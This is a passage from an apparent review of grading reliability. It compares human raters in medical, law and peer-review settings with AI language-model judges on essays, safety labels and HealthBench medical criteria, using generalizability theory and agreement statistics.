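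Later evidence was more favorable to checklists. In 2015, Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that had used both checklists and global rating scales in medical simulations. Scores from the two correlated at 0.76 on average. The review also pooled estimates of three kinds of reliability.

| Consistency between | Checklist | Global rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
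| Stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Raters agreed about equally well with the checklist and the global scale. Scores on the global scale were more consistent between stations and between items, but part of that advantage may not reflect better measurement. A rater who is impressed by a candidate may mark every item on a global scale a little higher, which raises consistency between items without adding information. Raters also use a global scale to judge the same qualities at each station, so its scores should correlate more across stations than those from checklists with different content.

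Qualified clinicians gave the global ratings in these exams. A surgeon who rates "technical skill" without a checklist still knows what a safe suture looks like. The results therefore support using generic criteria when graders already have the knowledge that a checklist would supply. They don't show whether a general AI judge has that knowledge.

### Case specificity

Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka studied how physicians reason through clinical problems in their 1978 book *Medical Problem Solving*. They found that a physician's performance on one case poorly predicted their performance on the next. This is called case specificity, and it is the medical counterpart of the person-by-task component in Brennan's science exam.

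Correlations between scores on different cases are commonly between 0.1 and 0.3. The Spearman–Brown formula shows what this means for an exam. If the average correlation between two cases is r, the reliability of a score averaged over n cases is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.2, an exam needs 16 cases to reach a reliability of 0.80. With 0.1, it needs 36.

Geoffrey Norman and colleagues asked in 2006 whether the case itself was responsible for the variation in scores. They analysed a large licensing exam in which each case came with several questions, so they could separate variation between cases from variation between questions about the same case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 6,342 medical students took part in Norman's study and that about 80% of the error variance was at the level of individual questions.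 For example, a student who recognized a heart attack might choose the right test and then the wrong drug. Norman and colleagues recommended using many cases with two or three questions each, because a long series of questions about one patient takes exam time that could go to another patient.

Case specificity is the variation in an examinee's performance from one case to another, and it would exist even if every grader were perfect. It therefore differs from physicians' disagreement over chatbot replies, which Borgohain and Mariathas see as a parallel.

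*Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* used simulated paediatric emergencies to compare a checklist with a global scale that described its rating levels. Every rater scored every candidate on every case, and reliability between raters was above 0.9 with both forms. Most of the variance came from differences between candidates and from differences in which cases each candidate handled well. Adding another emergency would therefore have improved this exam more than adding another rater, with either form.

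### Law exams with and without a point scheme

In the 1960s, 16 US law schools put the same one-hour question in their final exams on contracts. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and each professor then graded copies of all 80 on a five-point scale. *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968) reported an intraclass correlation of 0.58 for a single professor's grades and a reliability of 0.96 for the average grade from all the professors. The professors had no scoring guide, according to Nagl, who counts 17 of them.

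The two figures reflect the same amount of disagreement. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.58 for one grader becomes 0.73 for the average of two graders, 0.81 for three and 0.96 for 16. The 0.58 applies when a law school has one professor grade each exam, and the 0.96 applies when a researcher compares an AI judge with the panel's average.

The professors' grades were highly reliable, but it was unclear what they were rewarding. Their average grades correlated at 0.56 with the length of the answer and 0.25 with the quality of the handwriting. Two laymen also graded the answers, and their average correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average. A combination of answer length and the student's law school admission test score correlated with it at 0.68. Length may partly reflect quality, since a longer answer can cover more legal issues. But a correlation in the 0.60s with expert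 grades is possible without legal expertise, so a similar result from an AI judge would not by itself show such expertise.

A follow-up report, *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (1970), found that high grades correlated with writing about major rather than minor issues, arguing both sides while pushing strongly for one conclusion, and using legal jargon. Low grades correlated with poor handwriting and composition errors. A professor would defend the choice of issues and the style of argument as legal skill, but the link between handwriting and grades is harder to defend.

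More recent evidence comes from German law exams, which are graded from 0 to 18 points, with 4 needed to pass. In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every correction a different grade"), Hufeld took 15 student answers to a beginners' exam about the withdrawal of a restaurant licence. Twenty-three graders marked ten answers each, so every answer received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had a model solution but no point scheme, and Hufeld asked them to mark as they usually would.

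The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average. One answer received grades ranging from 4 to 14. Four answers had averages between 3 and 4 points, just below the pass mark, yet 27 of their 61 grades were passes.

Hufeld's intraclass correlations were 0.62, 0.86 and 0.50 for three groups of five answers, with very wide confidence intervals. Hufeld takes the variation as a sign that some answers are more controversial than others. But the published grades suggest that the coefficient was higher in the second group than in the first simply because the answers differed more in quality. Graders disagreed about as much in both groups, but one answer in the second was so good that some graders doubted it was genuine. The spread of quality also affected the coefficient for Lin's exam answers.

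Hufeld published every grade, so the variance components can also be calculated for each set of graders and the ten answers they shared. On average, 73% of the variance was between answers, 8% came from the graders' overall severity, and 19% was residual, which includes disagreement about particular answers. Hufeld had chosen answers from across the grade range, so the 73% would probably be lower in an ordinary pile of exams. Severity and the residual together amount to a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Removing the harshest and most lenient graders would not solve the problem, because most of the error was residual. For example, one grader gave two answers their lowest mark and another its highest.

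*KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2026) tested a point scheme on 16 answers to another public-law exam in Munich. All 14 graders received an outline solution. Eight also received the point scheme, which gave points for each section of the solution, and a table for converting the total into a grade. The graders did not know there were two groups.

| | Outline solution only | With point scheme |
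|---|---|---|
| Graders | 6 | 8 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest grade | 5.25 | 2.94 |
| The same gap for answers averaging below 4 points | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Average standard deviation of an answer's grades | 2.01 | 1.08 |
| Gap between the harshest and most lenient graders' averages | 3.00 | 1.94 |

For one weak answer, all eight graders with the scheme gave 2 or 3 points, while the six without it gave anything from 0 to 6. The two groups' average grades were almost the same, 5.89 with the scheme and 6.07 without it, so the scheme did not simply make grading harsher.

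The gap between the highest and lowest grades tends to grow with the number of graders, so the comparison put the group with the scheme at a disadvantage because it was larger. This also explains why Hufeld's gap of 6.47, from 15 or 16 graders, looks worse than the 5.25 here. Unguided graders disagreed to a similar extent in both exams, with standard deviations of 1.85 in Hufeld's and 2.01 in this one.

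The experiment was small and tested the points and the conversion table together. Some of the improvement, particularly near the pass mark, may have come from the table, which sets how many points a pass requires. Teachers who already grade with a complete solution could try adding such a table first, since it takes far less work than a full scheme.

Strecker and colleagues also discuss errors that a simple sum of points handles badly. German private law separates a contract of sale from the transfer of ownership. Lawyers broadly agree that confusing the two is a serious mistake, but disagree about whether a student should fail for it. If the scheme only withholds the points for that section, a student can make the mistake and still pass comfortably on the rest. The researchers suggest subtracting points from the total or letting the grader go below the calculated grade. Someone with legal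 knowledge has to decide which errors deserve this, just as the paediatrician had to decide to deduct eight points for ibuprofen.

Agreement between graders is not much better in newer work that uses no task-specific grading scheme. Nagl reports a single-rater intraclass correlation of 0.63 for three reviewers who independently graded case solutions in *BenGER*.

### Peer review in science

The largest body of evidence on how scientists judge written work comes from journal peer review. Reviewers usually receive generic criteria, such as originality and soundness, rather than a rubric written for the particular manuscript. In 2010, Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel published the first meta-analysis of agreement between reviewers, combining 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34 and the mean Cohen's kappa was 0.17. Studies with more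 manuscripts tended to find less agreement, so these averages may overstate it.

If one reviewer's reliability is 0.34, the average of three reviewers would have a reliability of 0.61. A journal would need eight reviewers to reach 0.80, more than most editors could find for every paper.

In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Both accepted roughly 23% of submissions, and random decisions at that rate would have differed about 35% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. That is twice the average for journal reviewers, but each committee decision drew on several reviews and a discussion.

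Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 grant reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and reported in 2018 that agreement on the scores was essentially zero. But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, and Elena Erosheva and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that such a narrow range of quality can by itself reduce agreement to zero.

Peer reviewers also disagree partly because editors deliberately choose them for different expertise. One may check the statistics and another the chemistry, and both can be right when only one recommends rejection. This makes peer review a poor benchmark for grading scientific answers. An AI judge could agree with reviewers as often as they agree with one another and still miss errors that a chemist with a rubric for the question would catch.

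### Where raters matter as much as tasks

In the Californian schools' science exam and the paediatric simulations, where raters had a prepared scoring instrument, scores depended much more on the task than on the rater. In the old essay exams and Bock's exam, scores depended as much on the rater as on the person being graded.

The law studies show large differences between raters, but they can't show whether raters matter more than tasks. Each used a single exam or question, so the effect of the task couldn't be separated out. The only relevant figure comes from Klein and Hart, who found that grades on the shared question correlated at 0.71 with grades in the whole course. This suggests that law students perform more consistently across questions than physicians do across cases, but the shared question was part of the final exam, which would raise the correlation.

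Routine exam data often have the same gap. Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*, developed a method for UK exams in which different pairs of raters mark different candidates. They estimate the variance separately for each exam question, which suits monitoring raters but doesn't measure how much a candidate's result would change with different questions.

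Near a pass mark, a grader working without guidance can decide whether someone passes, regardless of whether graders or tasks affect scores more. The human standard for an AI judge therefore depends on whether the human graders had a point scheme. Based on the standard deviations in the Munich experiment, two graders would typically differ by about 2.3 points on the same answer without a point scheme and by about 1.2 points with one. An AI judge that typically differs from a human grader by two points would look as good as another human grader if the humans had no point scheme, but clearly worse if they had one.

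## How scores vary with the AI judge

AI judges also differ in severity, and these differences are easier to study than those between human graders. People rarely have time to mark all of one another's papers, but a researcher can have a dozen models grade the same answers several times for a few hundred dollars. Researchers can estimate each judge's severity directly from this crossed design. *CyclicJudge* (2026) does this by subtracting the average of all the judges' scores from each judge's own average.

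The most detailed study of this kind, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), had 12 models from four companies grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of the models also graded 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection released in 2012. Each model graded each essay at least three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The 110,571 calls to the models cost about $460 in total.

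### Severity that correlations miss

ENEM essays receive up to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000. The same five competencies apply to every essay, so they are generic criteria. The human scores came from evaluators on websites where students submit practice essays. The table shows six of the 12 judges.

| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
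|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Llama 3.3 70B scored the same essays 219 points higher on average than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Correlation ignores constant differences, so the correlations of all 12 judges still lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation but marks 147 points below the human evaluators. Quadratic weighted kappa is partly sensitive to severity, but Opus 4.6 (0.35) and Sonnet 4.5 (0.36) have nearly the same kappa even though Opus 4.6 is 91 points harsher.

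Nobody recorded who the human evaluators were or how well they agreed, so the human average may be too high or too low. Such an error would shift all 12 judges by the same amount and leave the 219-point spread between them unchanged.

The English essays have a better human standard, because two trained raters graded each one. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the 11 judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it, depending on the set of essays. A range across 11 judges will usually be wider than a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'. Every judge gave lower marks than the humans on every set.

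The judges were much better at ranking the essays. On each set, the best judge's scores correlated with one human rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, while the two human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77. A model can therefore rank essays almost as well as a trained person while scoring them far too low. The human raters had trained on the scale, but the judges had only a written guide, so their severity resembles that of people who start grading without training.

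A G study of the Brazilian scores separates a judge's general severity from its disagreements about particular essays.

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay question | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge (severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge × essay question | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated calls | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Differences in how harshly judges grade are the largest source of error. Among the German law graders in Hufeld's experiment, who had no point scheme, these differences accounted for 8% of the variance. The comparison is loose because both shares depend on how much the answers vary.

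When Sunkavalli corrected each judge's scores for severity, the ranking of judges by agreement with the humans changed no more than chance would produce. A few adjacent judges swapped places, but the test could only have detected large changes. Severity therefore matters a great deal for a pass mark, but perhaps very little for choosing between judges.

Sunkavalli also looked for a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences the scores on separate criteria. The planned comparison suggested that AI judges were at least as prone to this as trained people, but a later check on the same essays suggested they were less prone, so the question is open. Grading each competency in a separate call roughly halved the effect for the cheaper judges.

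### Repeated calls and reworded prompts

A judge's scores vary from call to call, partly because of a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At a typical temperature of 0.7, nine of the 12 essay judges reached a dependability of at least 0.80 with one call, and the other three reached it with two. This calculation counts only run-to-run variation as error, so it shows whether a judge would give the same score again.

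The result is less favorable if the judge could have been a different model. A D study on the variance components above gives these values when it counts judge severity and disagreement between judges as error.

| Design | Dependability |
|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1 call | 0.60 |
| 1 judge, unlimited calls | 0.65 |
| 2 judges, 1 call each | 0.75 |
| 3 judges, 1 call each | 0.82 |

Asking a second judge once improves dependability more than repeating the first judge's call any number of times. Even the last row shows only how close the scores come to the average of many similar judges, and that average may be far from the human standard.

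Averaging repeated scores did not make the essay judges accurate. On the English essays, Sunkavalli averaged three calls to each judge and compared its typical error with the typical difference between the two human raters. The best judge did better than a second human on one of the four sets. On another set, its error was 3.54 points, nearly double the human raters' 1.88. Setting the temperature to 0 made the scores more repeatable but changed no judge's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so it did little to correct harsh judges.

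Pairwise verdicts can be less stable than scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. For most pairs, the verdicts hardly changed, but on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that pair. It took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. These figures are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the judges are small and old and the two answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled the answers' order between runs, so some of the changes in verdict reflect order rather than randomness.

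A judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies with about 541,000 judgments on three general benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but when answers were shown in both orders, those in its favoured position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a weaker version of the same bias. But nine of the 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, favoured a position by less than four percentage points.

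An AI judge can appear consistent only because the service that relays requests to it reuses earlier replies. When Anand first ran each judgment three times, the service returned a stored copy of the first reply in 99.8% of cases.

Paraphrasing the rubric tests whether its wording affects the scores, which repeating the same prompt cannot do. With a paraphrased rubric in Portuguese, Sunkavalli's judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to harsh, with a rank agreement of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. In English the agreement was only 0.56, below the 0.80 Sunkavalli had required, so which judges are harshest on English essays depends partly on how the rubric is phrased.

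Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose checking a judge's reliability before comparing it with people. They add typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the prompt and measure how consistently the judge still grades. They also require at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to reflect real differences between the answers, and take a lower figure as a sign that the model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that this percentage, like KR-20, also falls when the answers are similar in quality.

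### New versions of the same judge

Companies replace their models often, and a developer may switch judges without intending to change the grading standard. Sunkavalli's panel included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
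| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, scores would drop by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. The shifts may come partly from the hosting service, because all the judges ran on one platform and Sunkavalli could not separate the model's effect from that of the software around it.

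Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that anyone tracking only agreement would miss such shifts. But a change in kappa, the measure of agreement, doesn't show the direction or size of the shift, and a developer needs both to correct it. Regrading the same 20 essays with both versions of the judge detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, between the two Opus models, took about 100 essays.

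Claude Sonnet 4, one of the judges, graded the Brazilian essays but not the English ones, because its provider stopped serving it to accounts like Sunkavalli's during the study. A hospital or examination board that relied on a judge that was later withdrawn could be unable to check old results.

Some updates make little difference to pairwise judging. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on three sets of pairwise comparisons. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically reliable. This is consistent with the essay results, because a judge that only becomes harsher or more lenient still prefers the same answer in each pair.

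### Calibration on human-graded essays

Severity is the easiest of these errors to correct. In an analysis added after the study was registered, Sunkavalli took a small sample of ENEM essays with human scores, calculated how far each judge's average was from the human average, and shifted the judge's other scores by that amount. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, on 400 essays outside the sample. The figures are averaged over the 12 judges and 200 random draws.

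| Calibration | Human-graded essays used | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Shift by the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Shift by the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Shift by the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Shift and stretch the scale | 100 | 154 |

Calibrating on ten essays gave about three-quarters of the improvement that 100 did, so a first calibration needs few essays. A more elaborate method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, with an error of 178, because 100 essays were too few to estimate that distribution well.

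The remaining error is large for pass-or-fail decisions. With a threshold of 600 points, Nova Lite at first wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by their human scores, and wrongly passed 1%. After a shift based on 100 essays, wrongful failures fell to 10% but wrongful passes rose to 16%, so more than a quarter of the results still disagreed with the human scores. Some of these mismatches may come from errors in the human scores, but Sunkavalli seems right to conclude that no judge in the panel should decide passes and failures unaided.

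Correcting a judge's scores by a single shift also works only if the judge is equally harsh on good and bad answers. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Much of this pattern could result from grouping the essays by human score. An essay that an evaluator scored too generously is more likely to end up in the top group, where the judge's score will then look harsh.

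The English essays allow a fairer test, because they can be sorted by one human's scores and the AI judges' scores can be compared with the other human's. On two of the four sets, the judges were harsher on better essays. One set showed no such pattern, and on the last the judges were harsher on worse essays.

A correction for one rubric may not work with another. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall score instead of five separate ones, the change in severity ranged across judges from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Instance rubrics change with every question, so a developer with 1,000 medical questions cannot assume that a shift estimated on ten of them fits the rest. Collecting ten physician-graded answers for each question would require 10,000 gradings.

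### Disagreement about particular answers

Adjusting a judge's average score cannot correct it for being too harsh on one answer and too lenient on another. This was the main kind of disagreement in Messing's study of safety labels. Three judges decided whether 141 chatbot replies to requests involving hazards such as hate speech and self-harm were safe. Messing used five prompt wordings and three temperatures, and repeated each combination eight times, for 50,760 judgments at a cost of about $12.

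The item-by-judge component made up 43.9% of the variance. The judges labeled similar shares of replies "safe" but disagreed about which ones were unsafe. Prompt wording accounted for about 4% of the variance, and temperature also mattered little. Using one judge instead of three would have increased the error variance of the overall safety rate by 106%, so adding a judge is a better first step than refining the prompt.

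The 44% may not apply to AI judging in general. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and most of the disagreement came from a few borderline replies. The share rises to 87% with a statistical model designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Leaving out one judge at a time gives 33% to 45%, so no single unusual judge explains the result, but three judges are a small sample.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* compares AI judges with human raters. Thirty college students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two email replies for a version of the AP Chinese exam, an American test that can earn high-school students college credit. Two experienced exam raters and seven AI models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The AI judges had the official rubric and sample answers at several score levels.

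With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI judges. For the email replies, the variance components differed between the judges and the humans.

| Component | Human raters | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Rater | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Rater × task | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Student × rater | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Residual | 0.088 | 0.396 |

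The zero in the rater row seems to contradict the essay audit, since it implies that no AI judge was harsher than another on average. The next row explains much of the conflict, because it shows that a judge that was harsh on one email task was lenient on the other, so the differences cancelled out. On any single task, the variance in severity was 0.188 for the AI judges and 0.100 for the humans. The sample answers may also have kept the judges closer together, since Sunkavalli's judges had only a rubric. All of these estimates are imprecise because there were only two human raters and two email tasks.

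The AI judges disagreed much more than the human graders about who had done well on a particular task, with a residual more than four times as large. One human and two AI judges gave more reliable scores than three AI judges. For the emails, adding a second AI judge to a team of one human and one AI judge lowered reliability. The average gave each grader equal weight, so this reduced the human's share from a half to a third. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may agree more.

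Disagreement between judges can at least show which answers need a closer look. Messing had three AI judges assess 50 chatbot answers about political institutions, which nine people had already rated for favouring one country over another. The more an answer's label changed between judges, prompts and temperatures, the less often it matched the majority of the human raters, with a correlation of −0.68. A hospital could use the same signal to decide which gradings to send to a physician, but it would miss answers that all the judges misgraded in the same way.

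### Errors the judges share

Averaging the scores of several judges removes only the errors that they do not have in common. Suppose each judge's error has variance s, and the errors of any two judges correlate at r. The variance of the average of m judges' errors is

rs + (1 − r)s/m

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first stays the same. With r = 0.5, averaging three judges leaves an error variance of 0.5s + 0.5s/3 = 0.67s, so it removes only a third. The table gives the share that remains for other values.

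| Error correlation r | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 95% |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited panel is no better than two judges with independent errors.

Estimating r requires human scores or known correct answers. Yang and colleagues measured it for panels made of repeated calls to one model, using comparisons with known answers. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions of a panel's accuracy that assumed independent errors were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation reduced this to 0.8 points. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

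Sunkavalli's results give a rough value for the correlation between judges' errors on essays. After calibration on 100 essays, a typical judge's scores still missed the human scores by about 160 points, an error variance of about 25,700. Differences between judges and leftover run-to-run noise explain only about 4,300 of that, based on the variance components. The remaining 83% is common to all the judges. It includes errors in the human scores, which look like mistakes that every judge makes, so the true correlation must be lower than 0.83. At a correlation of 0.83, averaging all 12 judges would reduce the typical error only from 160 points to about 147.

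Anand found that five open-weight judges disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scoring scale. Yet mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable ranking, and more disagreement does not guarantee that the average score is more accurate.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for independence in a different kind of model, the decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five graded the same material from seven benchmarks, which the researchers divided into nine panels. Seven panels used mostly ordinal criteria, which have ordered levels such as 1 to 5.

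The judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven of these panels. The table shows the average quadratic weighted kappa for Jev and the three language models on three of the panels.

| Material | Between judges | Between judges and human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Casual dialogue | 0.61 | 0.50 |

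The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts on each of the seven panels. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did so in 94.8% of their verdicts. The cheaper models repeated the Decider's confident errors in 86.5% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%. The median verdict of a panel never reliably improved on that of its most accurate member.

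Some of these errors are open to dispute. On material rated by several people, Jev made 72 confident errors, 62 of them on items where the raters disagreed with each other. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the judges never saw. For the learners' essays, 36% of the human labels were in the top two of five levels, but Jev and the three language models each used those levels at most 4.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that the judges lacked some guidance on what deserves a high score, but they did not test this by adding such guidance. If they are right, a better rubric could correct this error, while adding more judges to the panel would not.

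### What carries over to medicine, law and science

Findings from essays and safety labels may not apply to medicine, law or science, because grading an essay on generic criteria rarely requires expert knowledge, such as whether a drug dose is correct. In expert fields, a judge's severity could matter less, because an instance rubric with yes-or-no criteria leaves little room to be harsh. Errors that judges share could matter more, because models that learned from similar texts may have the same gaps in their knowledge.

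A judge's rank on general tasks is also a poor guide to how well it recognizes correct answers. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels are objectively correct answers. The judges performed similarly at predicting preferences, with kappa from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, but differed much more at recognizing correct answers, with kappa from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

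No study yet seems to have had every AI judge score every medical answer several times, then measured how much of the variance comes from the answers, the judges and the repeated calls. Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance in HealthBench scores, but their raters were physicians. Expert fields do have panels of AI judges, such as the jury of models in the medical benchmark MedHELM and the 26 judges in a study of Thai bar exam answers.

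*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) is the closest medical counterpart to the essay audit. It compares AI judges with human raters on mental-health replies and separates general rater bias from disagreement about particular systems. The AI judges systematically gave higher scores than the humans, whereas nearly all the essay judges gave lower ones, so a developer cannot assume even the direction of a judge's bias in a new field. The AI judges agreed with the humans more on guidance and informativeness than on empathy and safety.

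Rao and Callison-Burch's other two panels covered chemistry answers and HealthBench replies, both scored on yes-or-no criteria. On the HealthBench replies, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, against 24.8% expected if the judges' errors were independent. The rate was far higher on the ordinal criteria. The researchers did not estimate variance components. In a fully crossed study in medicine, the model calls would probably be cheap, as they were for the essays. But measuring the errors that all the judges share would also require physicians' scores for the same replies, ideally from several physicians per reply.

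## Medicine: agreement between AI judges and physicians

Much of the evidence on AI judges in medicine comes from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message for a chatbot to answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

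The grader is GPT-4.1. It receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets that criterion. A program then adds up the points, as in the example of the feverish baby.

### How OpenAI checked the grader

Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria each for a single conversation. Another 34, the consensus criteria, apply to many conversations, and one of these concerns referring emergencies. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' only on the consensus criteria. The physicians judged 29,511 combinations of a reply and a criterion, usually with two physicians for each. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709. The physicians' macro F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

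Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of these combinations. They got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for the physicians, so GPT-4.1 predicted a physician's verdict at least as well as another physician did.

Both figures make agreement look stronger than it is. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two raters who each marked 77% as met at random would have a macro F1 of 0.50. When two raters mark the same share of criteria as met, macro F1 equals (1 + kappa)/2. On that assumption, 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 and 0.681 to about 0.36. The law and finance experts in *PRBench* reached a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as a second physician does, but physicians apply these criteria rather inconsistently.

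Like the *PRBench* comparison, the check does not test grading without the experts' criteria. Agnoli and colleagues relied on such criteria when they used GPT-4.1 and HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, on 3,474 health questions. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where a rubric warned of a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. The team's own coders had no clinical expertise, and the team could look for these claims only because physicians had listed them in advance.

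About 85% of the criteria in that study were each written for a single conversation, so they were not among the 34 on which OpenAI had checked the grader. GPT-4.1 may well grade them more accurately, since "recommends a double dose of warfarin" is easier to check than a general criterion about handling uncertainty. But HealthBench's physician verdicts cover only the 34, so they cannot confirm this.

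### Newer graders and successors

Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer judges on a sample of HealthBench replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 79.6% of the criteria, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 70.4%. The two decision models, Jev and the Decider, agreed on 77.1% and 75.4%. If physicians marked 77% of the criteria in this sample as met, as they did in HealthBench overall, a judge that marked every criterion as met would do about as well as most of these models. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here. These are also their makers' cheaper models, and GPT-4.1 did not grade the same sample, so the results don't show whether judges have improved.

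Newer benchmarks have changed the grader and the scoring but kept the physicians' rubrics. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, covers clinicians' work. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations by physicians in 50 countries and 26 specialties. The benchmark's scores are corrected for length, which *InclusionMed* (2026) connects to evidence that a reply's length can influence automated grading. *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, and gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of the criteria. It uses two judges, GPT-5.1 and a much smaller model that physicians supervised.

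Agreement can be much higher when the judge only has to find facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models checked whether AI-written clinical summaries contained particular facts. The jury's kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, against 0.67 for a single physician, though the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.66 to 0.92 for the jury and 0.49 to 0.83 for the physician). The jury also agreed with the physicians substantially more than any of its members alone, so someone who uses one model should expect lower agreement.

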